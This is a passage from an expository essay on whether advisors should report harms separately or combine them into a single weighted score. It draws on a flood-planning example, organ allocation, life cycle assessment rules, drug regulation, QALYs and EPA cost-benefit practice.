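However, the students' grades eventually showed which predictions were right, while no later event can show that one death is as bad as 80 displaced households. Dawes's results support using formulas to make forecasts and to apply weights that somebody has already chosen, but they can't show that those weights are right.

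Dawes did discuss one choice that depended on values. In the 1970s, the police in Denver wanted more effective bullets, while critics feared that these would cause worse injuries. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, and asked policymakers and members of the public how much each of these mattered. A formula with equal weights identified a bullet that both sides accepted. It was better than the existing bullet on all three measures, so nobody needed weights to prefer it. The separate ratings had already revealed this option, which both sides had missed while arguing about each bullet as a whole.

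### How far totals hide value choices

A mayor who sees only 0.333 can't tell which exchange rates produced it. None of these experiments shows whether she would realise that somebody had set those rates, or whether seeing three columns of harms would make her realise it. To find out, researchers could give one group the total, another the separate harms and a third both, and then ask each group what the chosen plan sacrifices and who decided that the sacrifice was worthwhile.

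The evidence supports the narrower claim that advice can change how people trade one goal against another while leaving them just as accurate, so a test of accuracy alone would miss the change. In the bracket experiment with two goals, this happened even though the screen showed the separate figures. Printing a breakdown beside a total may therefore not be enough to return the choice to the mayor. But the experiments give no firm reason to expect better decisions if the advisor only removes the total.

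## How to report harms separately and still help someone choose

A bare table of deaths, households and hectares leaves the mayor with all the work. An advisor can do much of it for her without setting an exchange rate, and then show her which judgement remains. It could follow six steps:

1. List each harm for each plan in its own unit, with a range.
2. Remove any plan that another plan dominates.
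3. Check that the remaining harms really conflict.
4. Apply any veto limits that the mayor has set.
5. Test whether the ranking changes across the acceptable weights, meaning the weights she could reasonably hold.
6. State which value judgement would favour each plan still on the list.

### Listing the harms and dropping Plan D

Suppose the city's forecasters add a range to each figure. The low end describes a mild storm and the high end a severe one.

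| | Deaths | Households forced to move | Hectares of wetland lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 (6–16) | 100 (80–130) | 400 (380–420) |
| Plan B | 14 (9–21) | 900 (750–1,050) | 50 (40–60) |
| Plan C | 20 (13–29) | 200 (160–260) | 150 (130–170) |

Plan A causes three fewer deaths than Plan B in the mild storm and five fewer in the severe one. The city will face the same storm whichever plan it builds, so A is safer than B even though their ranges for deaths overlap. The advisor should give ranges for the differences between plans as well as for each plan, because a reader who sees only the overlapping ranges might conclude that nobody knows which plan is safest.

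Plan C is better than plan D on all three harms, so the advisor should drop D. It should do this before rescaling, because including D swapped the order of B and C. The advisor should still mention D and explain why it dropped D, because the mayor may know of an advantage that the table omits, such as a lower price.

### Whether the harms really conflict

Some pairs of goals need no trade-off. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained language models to improve two qualities of their answers at once, using a weight to set how much each quality counted. Before training, they measured the conflict rate, or how often the two qualities favour different answers to the same prompt. They then checked which weights led to improvement in both qualities.

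| Quality paired with helpfulness | Who scored the training data | Conflict rate | Settings at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 3% | All |
| Coherence | People | 7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 20% | Two of five |
| Length | People | 23% | One |
| Brevity | People | 77% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19% | None |

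One model can be both correct and helpful, so asking users to choose between the two would give them what Tsoi and Dönmez call "a false choice". Brevity does compete with helpfulness, so it makes sense to let users adjust that balance.

The conflict rate did not predict the results for the data that GPT-4 scored. The models trained on that data wrote long, repetitive answers, and when Tsoi and Dönmez limited the repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The apparent conflict came at least partly from how the models wrote and how the researchers scored them. The researchers trained each model only once and relied on automatic scoring, so their figures are rough.

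The same count works for the flood plans. Deaths and households give opposite rankings in only one of the three pairs, B against C. Deaths and wetland give opposite rankings in two pairs, and households and wetland in all three. Plan A is best on both deaths and households, so the mayor can choose or reject it without deciding how many displaced households equal one death. She only has to decide whether the lives and homes together outweigh the wetland.

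### Limits that the mayor sets

A veto limit can be easier to state than a weight. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes doctors planning internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer. A doctor may aim to cover more than 95% of the tumour but refuse any plan that covers less than 90%. She may also want the bladder to receive less than 513 centigrays, with an absolute limit of 601. If every plan that reaches 95% comes close to the bladder limit, she can lower her target for the tumour.

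The software also searches just outside her limits for much better plans that she may have overlooked. A flood advisor could do the same. If the mayor allows at most 500 displaced households, the advisor should tell her that this limit rules out the plan that spares the most wetland, so that she knows this if she chooses to keep it.

She also has to say which figure the limit applies to. With a limit of 1,000 households, Plan B passes on its central forecast of 900 but fails on its high forecast of 1,050. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends applying limits to the cautious end of the range and fixing them before anyone sees the results. Fixing them early stops people from choosing limits to suit the option they already prefer. Lonkar writes about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a good average can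 hide a misplaced decimal point.

A limit can also allow exceptions. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, proposes giving livers to the patients who would benefit most, unless that means passing over someone at high risk of dying soon for a small or uncertain gain. A large, well-supported gain could still justify passing over that person. This is less arbitrary than a fixed cut-off, though someone still has to decide which gains count as small.

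Suppose the mayor's only limit is 30 deaths in a severe storm. All three plans meet it, since the highest forecast is 29.

### Testing the ranking across acceptable weights

The advisor can now apply the rule behind Wang's reward models, and rank one plan above another only if every acceptable set of weights does. Sen worked out the formal version of this idea in 1970, for comparing gains and losses between people. Nobody needs an exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and other Romans' suffering to judge that burning Rome was bad. If W is the set of acceptable weights and S is the harm score, then:

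X ranks above Y if S(X) < S(Y) for every set of weights in W

The result is a partial ordering, which may leave some pairs of plans unranked. If W contains a single set of weights, every pair is either ranked or tied. Even if W contains every set of positive weights, a plan still ranks above any plan it dominates.

These are the harm scores at several weights, with rescaling over Plans A, B and C:

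| Weights on deaths, households, wetland | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.460 | 0.523 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.520 | 0.436 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.420 | 0.452 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.682 |
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.680 | 0.332 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.280 | 0.396 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.364 |

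Suppose every weight must lie between 0.30 and 0.40. The first three rows are the corners of that range. The gap between two plans' scores changes linearly with the weights, so it is smallest at a corner. Plan A has the lowest score at all three corners, so it has the lowest score everywhere in the range, and the advisor can recommend it without choosing exact weights. The advisor can't rank B and C, because each scores lower than the other at some corner.

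A's lead is small when wetland has a weight of 0.40. At that weight, B overtakes A if the advisor keeps the same exchange rates but uses the mild-storm figures. The test should therefore cover the forecasts as well as the weights.

If each weight can be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60, any of the three plans can win. A wins with equal weights, B wins with 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60, and C wins with 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. C doesn't win at any corner of this wider range, so an advisor that checked only the corners would wrongly report that C can never win. Checking the corners is enough to compare two plans, but finding every possible winner requires checking the weights between them too.

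The mayor needs to see these ranges as exchange rates before she can sensibly choose between them. With weights from 0.30 to 0.40, one death counts the same as 60 to 107 displaced households. With weights from 0.20 to 0.60, it counts the same as 27 to 240. She or the council has to say which rates are reasonable, because an advisor that picks a narrow range for her is also picking Plan A.

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which Risto Lahdelma, Joonas Hokkanen and Pekka Salminen introduced in 1998, measures how much of the range favours each plan. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random and counts how often each plan comes first. It can vary the forecasts at the same time. For the central flood forecasts, with all sets of weights in the range equally likely, the shares are:

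| Range of each weight | Plan A first | Plan B first | Plan C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 0 to 1 | 55% | 29% | 16% |

The method also gives the average of the weights that make each plan win. For C in the middle row, these averages are about 0.22 on deaths, 0.35 on households and 0.43 on wetland, which helps the mayor see what priorities lead to C. The percentages are less helpful because they depend on the range and on treating all the weights in it as equally likely. An advisor that ranked the plans by these percentages would create another aggregate score.

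### The report to the mayor

The advisor could put the table of forecasts first and then write:

> Plan D is out because Plan C is better on all three harms. Plans A, B and C all meet your limit of 30 deaths in a severe storm. Compared with Plan A, Plan B would save 350 hectares but cause 4 more deaths and displace 800 more households. Plan C would save 250 hectares compared with Plan A but cause 10 more deaths and displace 100 more households. Plan A is the best choice if neither saving justifies the added deaths and displacement. Otherwise, Plan B is best if saving 6 lives and 100 hectares matters more to you than keeping 700 households in their homes, and Plan C is best if keeping those households in their homes matters more. If you consider 10 deaths, 800 displaced households and 350 lost hectares similarly bad, with none more than a third worse than another, Plan A comes first on the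 central forecasts, though Plan B can overtake it in a mild storm. If one of those three harms may be three times as bad as another, any of the three plans can come first.

The mayor can disagree with any of these judgements without knowing what a weight is. If she is still unsure, the advisor can offer even swaps, a method John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1998. It makes two plans equal on one harm at a time, so that the harm no longer affects the choice.

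Suppose the mayor compares Plan A with Plan B. The advisor asks how much extra wetland she would give up to cut B's deaths from 14 to 10, and she says 100 hectares. It then asks how much more she would give up to cut B's displaced households from 900 to 100, and she says 200. Adding these 300 hectares to the 50 that B already loses makes B as good, for her, as an imaginary plan with 10 deaths, 100 displaced households and 350 hectares lost. Plan A has the same deaths and displacements but loses 400 hectares, so she prefers B.

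Her two answers can be rough, as long as she can tell whether they add up to less than 350 hectares, which leads to B, or more, which leads to A. Her rate can also vary, for example if the first hundred displaced households matter more to her than the last hundred. But the method can't settle the choice if she can't say whether the total is above or below 350, as might happen if the plans are incommensurable.

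### Livers and lungs

A liver from a dead donor can go to a very sick patient far away or a less sick one nearby. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated different US rules for this choice, using patient and donor records from 2010 and 2011 and averaging 20 runs of each rule. Apart from the most urgent cases, one family of rules ranks patients by:

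score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor's hospital

If λ is 0.02 points per mile, a patient 500 miles farther away needs ten more points of urgency to rank equally. If λ is zero, distance doesn't count. Nobody can tell from 0.02 how many patients will die, so the researchers reported each rule's results separately, including deaths, transport distance, the share of livers that travel by air, and how much patients' sickness at transplant varies between regions.

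Wang describes comparing hundreds of versions of the liver allocation rules, plotting the Pareto frontiers, and leaving policymakers to choose among the rules on those frontiers. The hospital still gets a single ranking of patients whenever a liver arrives. The policymakers see the separate outcomes earlier, when they are choosing the rule and have time to argue about it.

Some of the same researchers then worked with the committee that sets the US rules for allocating donor lungs. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of weights and trained a fast model to predict the outcomes of other sets. They plotted deaths on the waiting list against the median distance that lungs travel. Reducing the weight on efficient transport saved lives, but the gains tailed off once the weight fell to about 10%. For children, the curve showed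 that a weight of 15 to 20% achieved nearly the same transplant rate as the 30% that an informal analysis had suggested.

The committee adopted 10% for transport and 20% for children, and the rule took effect in March 2023. The researchers' simulations suggested it would cut deaths on the waiting list by about 20%, while an independent simulation suggested about 40%. Both used a model in which doctors accept organs as they did under the old rules.

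The plots made a technical choice much easier to discuss, but they also influenced it. A bend in a curve shows where each additional life saved starts to require much more transport. It doesn't show how much transport a life is worth, and the committee could reasonably have chosen a point beyond the bend. A plot with two axes also leaves out other outcomes. In the independent simulation, for example, transplant rates rose for children and fell for patients aged 65 and over.

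The liver rules have taken longer. The US transplant network reported that its liver committee was about to start using mathematical optimisation in its decisions (OPTN, 2024). The federal government then told the network to pause work on the new scoring system (OPTN, 2025). In January 2026 the network approved a new liver allocation project for development (OPTN, 2026).

### Asking for another plan in plain words

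A mayor who dislikes all three plans may want something in between. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a tool that lets her ask for this without setting any weights herself. A language model turns her request into weights, targets, limits or a priority order, and ordinary optimisation software finds a matching option. The model then explains how it interpreted her request.

In one example, a user asked to weigh the cost and speed of deliveries equally and got an option that cost €9,000, with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asked for about 30 minutes and got an option that cost €25,000 and averaged 34 minutes. The user found that too expensive, asked for something in between, and got one that cost €14,000 and averaged 35 minutes.

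Weighting cost and time equally put a price on each minute that the user never saw. The software rescaled costs over a range of €96,000 and times over a range of 20 minutes, so equal weights made one minute worth €4,800. Cutting the time from 36 minutes to 35 would have cost €5,000, so the software stopped at 36. Both ranges also included dominated options, and if the software had removed these first, a minute would have been worth exactly €5,000 and the two options would have tied. ParetoChat told the user that each goal had a weight of 50%, but it would have been more useful to say that one minute was worth €4,800.

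Ceyhan tested the tool with a language model playing the decision-maker. A hidden formula scored each option the model looked at, which stood in for its preferences. The shortfall is 0% if the final choice is the best on the Pareto frontier and 100% if it is the worst. These are the averages for problems with three goals and a weighted sum as the hidden formula:

| Method | Options reviewed | Shortfall | Best option found |
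|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoChat | 6.1 | 4.2% | 1 of 30 runs |
| ParetoChat, with instructions to try at least 15 times | 10.9 | 1.7% | 9 of 30 |
| User sets a target for each goal | 18.1 | 1.6% | 7 of 30 |
| User says which goals to improve or relax | 17.8 | 6.4% | 0 of 30 |

ParetoChat needed far fewer options to get fairly close to the best one. But it had the largest shortfall in every type of problem when a curved formula replaced the weighted sum. No people took part, so the test can't show whether a mayor would understand the options or choose well among them.

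The tool also misread some requests. In a trial on real courier data, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat put a weight of 0.8 on delay, which gave 288 minutes in total, and gave the same answer when the user asked again. On the third request, it raised the weight to 0.9 and reached 285 minutes. It gave delay strict priority only after the user named that method. But the user could see and correct the weights, which would be impossible with a model that offered only a recommendation.

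Requests for a compromise matter because a weighted sum can miss a compromise plan completely. Suppose engineers could build Plan E, with 15 deaths, 500 displaced households and 250 hectares lost. No other plan dominates it, but whatever the weights, at least one other plan has a better weighted sum. An optimiser that varied only the weights would never find Plan E, although the mayor might prefer it because it avoids the worst result on every harm. A search with limits, such as "at most 600 households and 300 hectares", could find it.

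### How a table steers its reader

A separate report also involves choices about which harms to list, and these can favour one plan. Splitting one harm into two can give it more weight. Leaving out a harm has a larger effect, because the mayor can't weigh what she doesn't see. The advisor should agree the list of harms with her before it calculates results, and note anything important that it couldn't estimate.

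Removing dominated plans keeps them from biasing the reader as well as the formula. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding an option that only one of the others dominates makes people more likely to choose the one that dominates it. Only C dominates D, so listing D could make C look better. Later researchers found that this effect often disappears when people see pictures or real products, but is more reliable with tables of numbers like the mayor's.

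People can also overlook a harm when it is reported in unfamiliar units. Christopher Hsee asked people in 1996 how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, because they couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Similarly, most mayors know what displacing 900 households means but have little sense of how much 400 hectares of wetland is. The advisor could add that this is, for example, 40% of the wetland in the district.

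The order in which an advisor presents plans matters too. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick found in 1998 that candidates in Ohio elections gained about 2.5 percentage points on average when their names came first on the ballot. Voters often know little about minor candidates, so the effect on a mayor who studies three plans may be smaller. In a conversation, the first plan can also influence which plans she asks for next. Ceyhan cites earlier research in which people's final choice could depend on where they started and which options they saw along the way.

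The city can easily check for these effects by giving two groups of staff the same forecasts, with the plans and harms in a different order for each group, and seeing whether they choose differently. In a conversation, the advisor could start again from another plan and see whether the mayor makes the same choice. The advisor should also record the plans it dropped, the limits and weights it used, and who set them. If it adds a recommendation, the mayor should see it only after she has written down her own view of the trade-off. The engineers in the bracket experiment often followed random suggestions even with all the figures in front of them.

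## Rules that forbid, allow or require a single score

The mayor can ask her advisor for any format she likes, but many companies, drug regulators and health services must follow rules about when they may add different harms together.

### Environmental claims about products

Life cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. One paint may cause less global warming while another releases fewer toxic chemicals. Analysts can rescale such effects, weight them and add them up into a single score, which a company might want to advertise.

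ISO 14044, the main international standard for life cycle assessment, forbids weighting environmental impacts into a single score in studies meant to support a public "comparative assertion". This is a claim that a product is better than, or equal to, a competing product with the same function. The studies must compare products one category at a time, across a sufficiently comprehensive set of categories, so a paint maker can't report global warming and leave out toxicity. NIST, the US standards agency, quotes the standard in the instructions for its software for comparing building products, and tells users who plan to make an environmental claim to select "No Weighting". A company may still use weights to choose between its own designs.

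The rule protects both shoppers and competitors. In the article *Weighting*, life cycle consultant Meijer warns that people may choose weights, consciously or not, that give the result they want. Each paint's maker could then advertise its own as the greener one. Shoppers are not experts and would not know which weights produced the score.

Meijer also gives the usual reply that anyone who chooses between products on several criteria weighs them anyway, and that it may be better to write the weights down. This is a good reason for shoppers to use their own weights, but a poor reason to let the seller choose them.

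In 2022, ISO published ISO/TS 14074, a technical specification on weighting and single scores. ISO (2022) describes its requirements as additional to those of ISO 14044, so that standard's ban remains. The specification covers how to select or develop weights and what to document. It recommends no particular weighting method, because all of them depend on value choices.

### The European Union's footprint score

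The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/2279* (2021) sets out a method that covers 16 kinds of environmental impact. Analysts divide each impact by a world total, multiply it by a fixed weight that the EU chose, and add up the results. Every company uses the same weights, so no seller can choose the ones that suit its product.

Each weight combines how much an impact matters with how robust the data and models for it are, according to the European Commission's *Normalisation, weighting, and integration* (2025). Climate change has a robustness factor of 0.87 and a final weight of 21%, while toxicity has a factor of 0.17 and a weight of about 2%. If we divide out the robustness factors, climate change matters only about twice as much as toxicity, but it counts ten times as much in the score.

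This can change which product wins. Suppose two jackets differ only in these impacts, measured in the method's rescaled units:

| | Climate change | Toxicity | Score with weights of 21 and 2 | Score with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket P | 1 | 6 | 33 | 8 |
| Jacket Q | 2 | 1 | 44 | 5 |

Lower is better, so P scores better with the official weights and Q scores better without the robustness factors. Poor data on toxic chemicals justify a wide range around the estimate, but they don't make the chemicals less harmful. But most of the experts who commented wanted to keep the robustness factors, which they thought helped people interpret the results. Eight opposed removing them and two supported it.

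The European Commission is revising the method. Its 2025 proposal would add microplastics and the effects of land use on biodiversity, and calculate subtotals for human health, ecosystems and resources before the single score. The Commission also planned to update the world totals and test them in 2026.

The EU's approach is closer to ISO's than it first appears, at least for clothes. The method is voluntary, and *Product Environmental Footprint Category Rules (PEFCR) Apparel and Footwear* (Technical Secretariat of the PEFCR for Apparel and Footwear, 2025) bars companies from using the single score in communications with consumers. Companies can instead publish facts about at least the four most relevant impacts.

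Environmental groups want similar limits for other products. EEB's *Environmental Footprint Methods* (2026), a position paper from a European federation of such groups, argues that a single score gives a "false sense of precision" and makes the method look complete, although it barely covers biodiversity or microplastics. If a label shows a score, EEB wants at least the three most relevant impacts next to it. EEB also doubts that common weights and rules keep sellers' interests out of the score. Companies pay a high fee for a vote on the clothing rules, and EEB says the way those rules measure durability can favour the synthetic fibres used in fast fashion.

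### Benefits and risks of medicines

Drug regulators must decide whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), assessors list the most important ones in an effects table. A simplified, made-up example for a cancer drug might look like this:

| Effect | Unit | New drug | Old drug | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median survival | Months | 12 | 9 | One large trial |
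| Serious infection | % of patients | 15 | 5 | Similar in all trials |
| Nerve damage | % of patients | 8 | 2 | Few cases, short follow-up |

The table has no total. The agency's committee weighs the rows and explains its conclusion in writing. Before the EMA settled on this format, it tested numerical multi-criteria models in a project that began in 2009. Lawrence Phillips, who also worked on Nutt's ranking of drug harms, helped with the tests. The project team favoured the table for general use but thought full models could be useful in difficult cases.

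The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies even more on words. In 2012, Congress told it to adopt a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks. Its framework is a grid with four rows: the disease, the current treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each row, reviewers record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They can use numbers for individual effects, but the agency was concerned that a formula could obscure the expert judgement behind it.

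Supporters of a numerical score argue, like Meijer, that regulators should write down their weights. Filip Mussen, Sam Salek and Stuart Walker proposed a weighted sum for this purpose in 2007. In 2011, Tommi Tervonen and colleagues compared antidepressants with stochastic acceptability analysis, so that a regulator would not have to choose exact weights.

A single score can help a committee make consistent decisions. A committee that approves this cancer drug accepts ten more serious infections and six more cases of nerve damage per 100 patients in exchange for three more months of median survival. If it later rejects a drug with a better balance, the contradiction may be hard to see from the written reasons for the two decisions. But a regulator doesn't have to find one trade-off between benefits and harms that is right for everyone. It can approve a drug that some well-informed patients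 would reasonably choose, and those patients and their doctors then need to see each outcome separately to decide.

In 2015, the FDA approved an obesity implant that had missed a target in its main trial. Patients with a working implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the target of 10. The agency approved it partly because a survey showed that some patients would accept the implant's risks for that much weight loss. The survey measured how patients weighed risk against weight loss, but the agency did not have to impose one patient's trade-off on another.

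### Quality-adjusted life years

A health service with a fixed budget also has to compare treatments for different diseases. An effects table for a cancer drug and another for a hip replacement don't show which one is the better use of the money. Many health systems therefore use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY):

QALYs = years of life × quality weight

The quality weight is 1 for full health and 0 for death. A treatment that adds two years of life at a weight of 0.8 provides 1.6 QALYs. If it costs £60,000 more than the current treatment, the extra cost is £37,500 per QALY.

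NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, requires this calculation in its standard appraisals. For years its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the British government announced a rise to £25,000 to £35,000. NICE can also multiply the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for severe diseases. With the 1.2 multiplier, the treatment in the example costs £31,250 per QALY, which is within the new range. The rule protects unidentified patients who would lose care if the health service spent too much on the treatment being assessed.

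Since 2010, US law has barred the government from using a threshold based on quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide what Medicare covers or pays for. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Under a 2022 law, officials negotiating Medicare drug prices also may not use research in a way that values extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extending someone else's.

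These laws respond to the objection that QALYs assign less value to extending a disabled person's life. Suppose life with paralysis has a quality weight of 0.6. A drug that adds ten years of life gains 10 QALYs for someone in full health but only 6 for someone who is paralysed. At $100,000 per QALY, that justifies spending $1 million on the first person but only $600,000 on the second. The weights usually come from surveys of the general public, who often rate life with a disability lower than disabled people do. In 2019, the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, called for a ban on QALYs in Medicare and in Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes.

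Defenders reply that analysts mostly compare treatments for the same patients, so the low weight applies to both treatments. They add that raising the weight creates another problem. If life with paralysis has a weight of 1, the drug gains 10 QALYs for everybody, but a cure for paralysis gains none, because quality of life was already scored at the maximum. With a weight of 0.6, ten years of life after a cure would gain 4 QALYs. Health economists call this trade-off the QALY trap.

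The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organisation that assesses drug prices, reports two totals, one in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and one that counts each added year of life equally, whatever the patient's health. The second total gives no extra credit for better health during those years. A large gap between the totals shows that the quality weights are affecting the result.

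Peter Neumann and Milton Weinstein, who study cost-effectiveness, objected to the 2010 law in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They described the hope that the country could avoid the trade-offs that QALYs make visible as "magical thinking". The law does leave Medicare without a standard way to compare spending on different diseases. But this does not refute the disability objection, because a country can face its trade-offs without accepting that extending a disabled person's life is worth less.

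### Clean air without a dollar value

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how many deaths and illnesses its air pollution rules would prevent and converted them into dollars. When it tightened the limit on fine particles in 2024, it told the public both how many deaths the change could prevent and the total net benefits in dollars. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) gives the EPA's estimates for 2032 as up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and up to $46 billion in net benefits.

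In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, beginning with a rule on new gas turbines. The 2024 proposal for that rule came with an estimate of up to $670 million in long-term health benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule requires much smaller cuts in pollution and has no such estimate.

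EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) still gives the costs in dollars and the emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone, in tons. The rule tightens the limit for some turbines and loosens it for large, efficient ones, so the results depend on how many of those companies build. Adding up the yearly emissions gives these totals:

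| | Two large, efficient turbines | Four large, efficient turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Net savings for operators, at a 3% discount rate | $33.8 million | $87.0 million |
| Net change in nitrogen oxides, 2027 to 2032 | 765 tons less | 220 tons more |
| Deaths and illnesses | No estimate | No estimate |

The analysis describes the health effects, including asthma attacks and premature death, in words. The rows also cover different periods. The savings include 30 years of fuel for each efficient turbine, but the count of emissions stops in 2032, when the turbines will still be running.

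EPA says it made the change partly because its earlier estimates gave the public a "false sense of precision", a phrase EEB also uses against the footprint score. It also cites its shortcut for smaller rules, which applied one national average benefit to each ton of pollution, although a ton does more harm near a city than in an empty desert. The agency also thinks the benefits are less certain where the air already meets national standards. It says it will put dollar values on them again once it has enough confidence in the models. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetizing the human health impact doesn't mean the agency isn't considering or valuing it.

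Business groups have long made a separate complaint, that the agency gives too much weight to fine particles when it regulates other pollutants, such as mercury, as Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell, explained (Bracewell, 2026). Hubbell and Krupnick answer that an analysis should count every effect of a rule, intended or not. For example, the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit of 1974 was meant to save fuel, but it also reduced road deaths.

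Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, also reject the argument from uncertainty. EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and scientific panels had repeatedly reviewed its methods. The national standards are policy choices, and the evidence points to harm below them too. Costs are also uncertain, but the turbine analysis covers that uncertainty in six lines and still reports costs in dollars. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating health benefits, so he is defending his own work, but anyone can check in the agency's document that it treated costs and benefits differently.

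Several health and environmental groups sued EPA in March 2026. NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life* accuses the agency of counting industry's costs but not the value of cleaner air. The oil and gas industry also challenged the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, says in another comment on Bracewell's site that the agency has to consider both costs and benefits, but that courts have not said exactly how.

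EPA's point about national averages is a fair objection to forecasting the harms, but not to pricing them. To convert tons of pollution to dollars, analysts predict how it spreads, then how many people it will kill or make ill, and then put a dollar value on those harms. Someone who objects to pricing lives can skip the last step and report the deaths, with a wide range if necessary. EPA skipped the forecast of deaths too, so its analysis does not report the separate outcome that matters to the mayor. It is like a flood table that gives each plan's cost in dollars and the depth of the water in metres, but not the number of people who drown.

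Even a rough range for deaths would have helped readers. At the $11.6 million per death that FEMA once used, savings of $87 million are worth about 7.5 lives. With a range, readers could have judged whether the extra pollution over the turbines' lifetimes would kill more people than that. Those who reject any price on a life could have compared the deaths with the savings directly.

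## When one number is the better advice, and when it is not

Anyone who decides from a table of separate harms has to combine them somehow, even if only mentally. In *On dashboards and indicators*, Fleurbaey (2026) uses this to make a strong case for totals. If a government's decisions are consistent with each other, they reflect a ranking that a numerical formula can represent. An advisor that supplies only a dashboard (a set of separate indicators) leaves the government to construct the formula itself.

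The argument for a single score gets stronger as the number of decisions grows. An agency that reviews hundreds of flood schemes can easily spend millions to prevent a death in one town and refuse to spend thousands to prevent one in the next.

### Lives lost through inconsistent spending

Tengs and Graham tried to measure the losses from such inconsistency, and cost-benefit analysts often cite their estimate. Tengs et al. (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, gathered cost estimates for 587 measures. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, the median injury-prevention measure $48,000, and the median control on toxic substances $2.8 million.

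For the 1996 study, Tengs and Graham used the 185 measures that had national figures. They asked experts how many of the people concerned already received each measure, and used the answers to estimate current spending and the years of life it saved. Then they imagined reallocating the same money, starting with the measure that cost least per life-year saved and working up until the money ran out.

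According to Tengs's summary for NCPA, a US think tank, the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The reordered spending would have saved 1.23 million years. Tengs and Graham estimated the difference at 60,200 lives a year.

The summary also works through ten measures that together cost $210 million. One was an emission control at phosphorus plants, at $5.4 million per life-year. Another was screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, at $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would reach the 20% of babies who missed it and add 192 years of life. Tengs compared several ways to spend the whole $210 million:

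| What gets money first | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Current spending | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most life-years | 8,357 |
| Measures with the lowest total cost | 8,367 |
| Measures that affect the most people | 8,999 |
| Measures with the lowest cost per life-year | 9,325 |

The last rule was bound to do well, because the comparison counts only money and years of life. The table shows how much the other rules lose by that standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is right.

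The law professor Lisa Heinzerling attacked the study when Graham became head of the White House office that Sunstein later led. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that EPA had never implemented 79 of the study's 90 environmental measures. Tengs had told the Senate that the study assumed only 20 of its 185 measures were not implemented at all. It must therefore have treated at least 59 rules that were not in force as at least partly implemented, and money that no one was spending on those rules could not be moved to sickle cell screening.

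Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, stood by the finding that reallocation would save lives. She explained the 59 rules by saying that, according to the experts, some firms had adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, called this assumption questionable for controls that cost millions per life saved, and pointed out that Tengs still hadn't named the rules or said how widely firms followed them.

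This flaw probably doesn't overturn the main result. By Tengs's figures, all 139 government regulations in the study cost $4.11 billion, about a fifth of the total. Even if none of that money was really being spent, spending the other four fifths on the most cost-effective measures first would still save at least four fifths of the 1.23 million life-years, or about 990,000, compared with 592,000 at most under actual spending. The exact figure is less certain because the list also contains duplicates, including a control on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants that appears five times.

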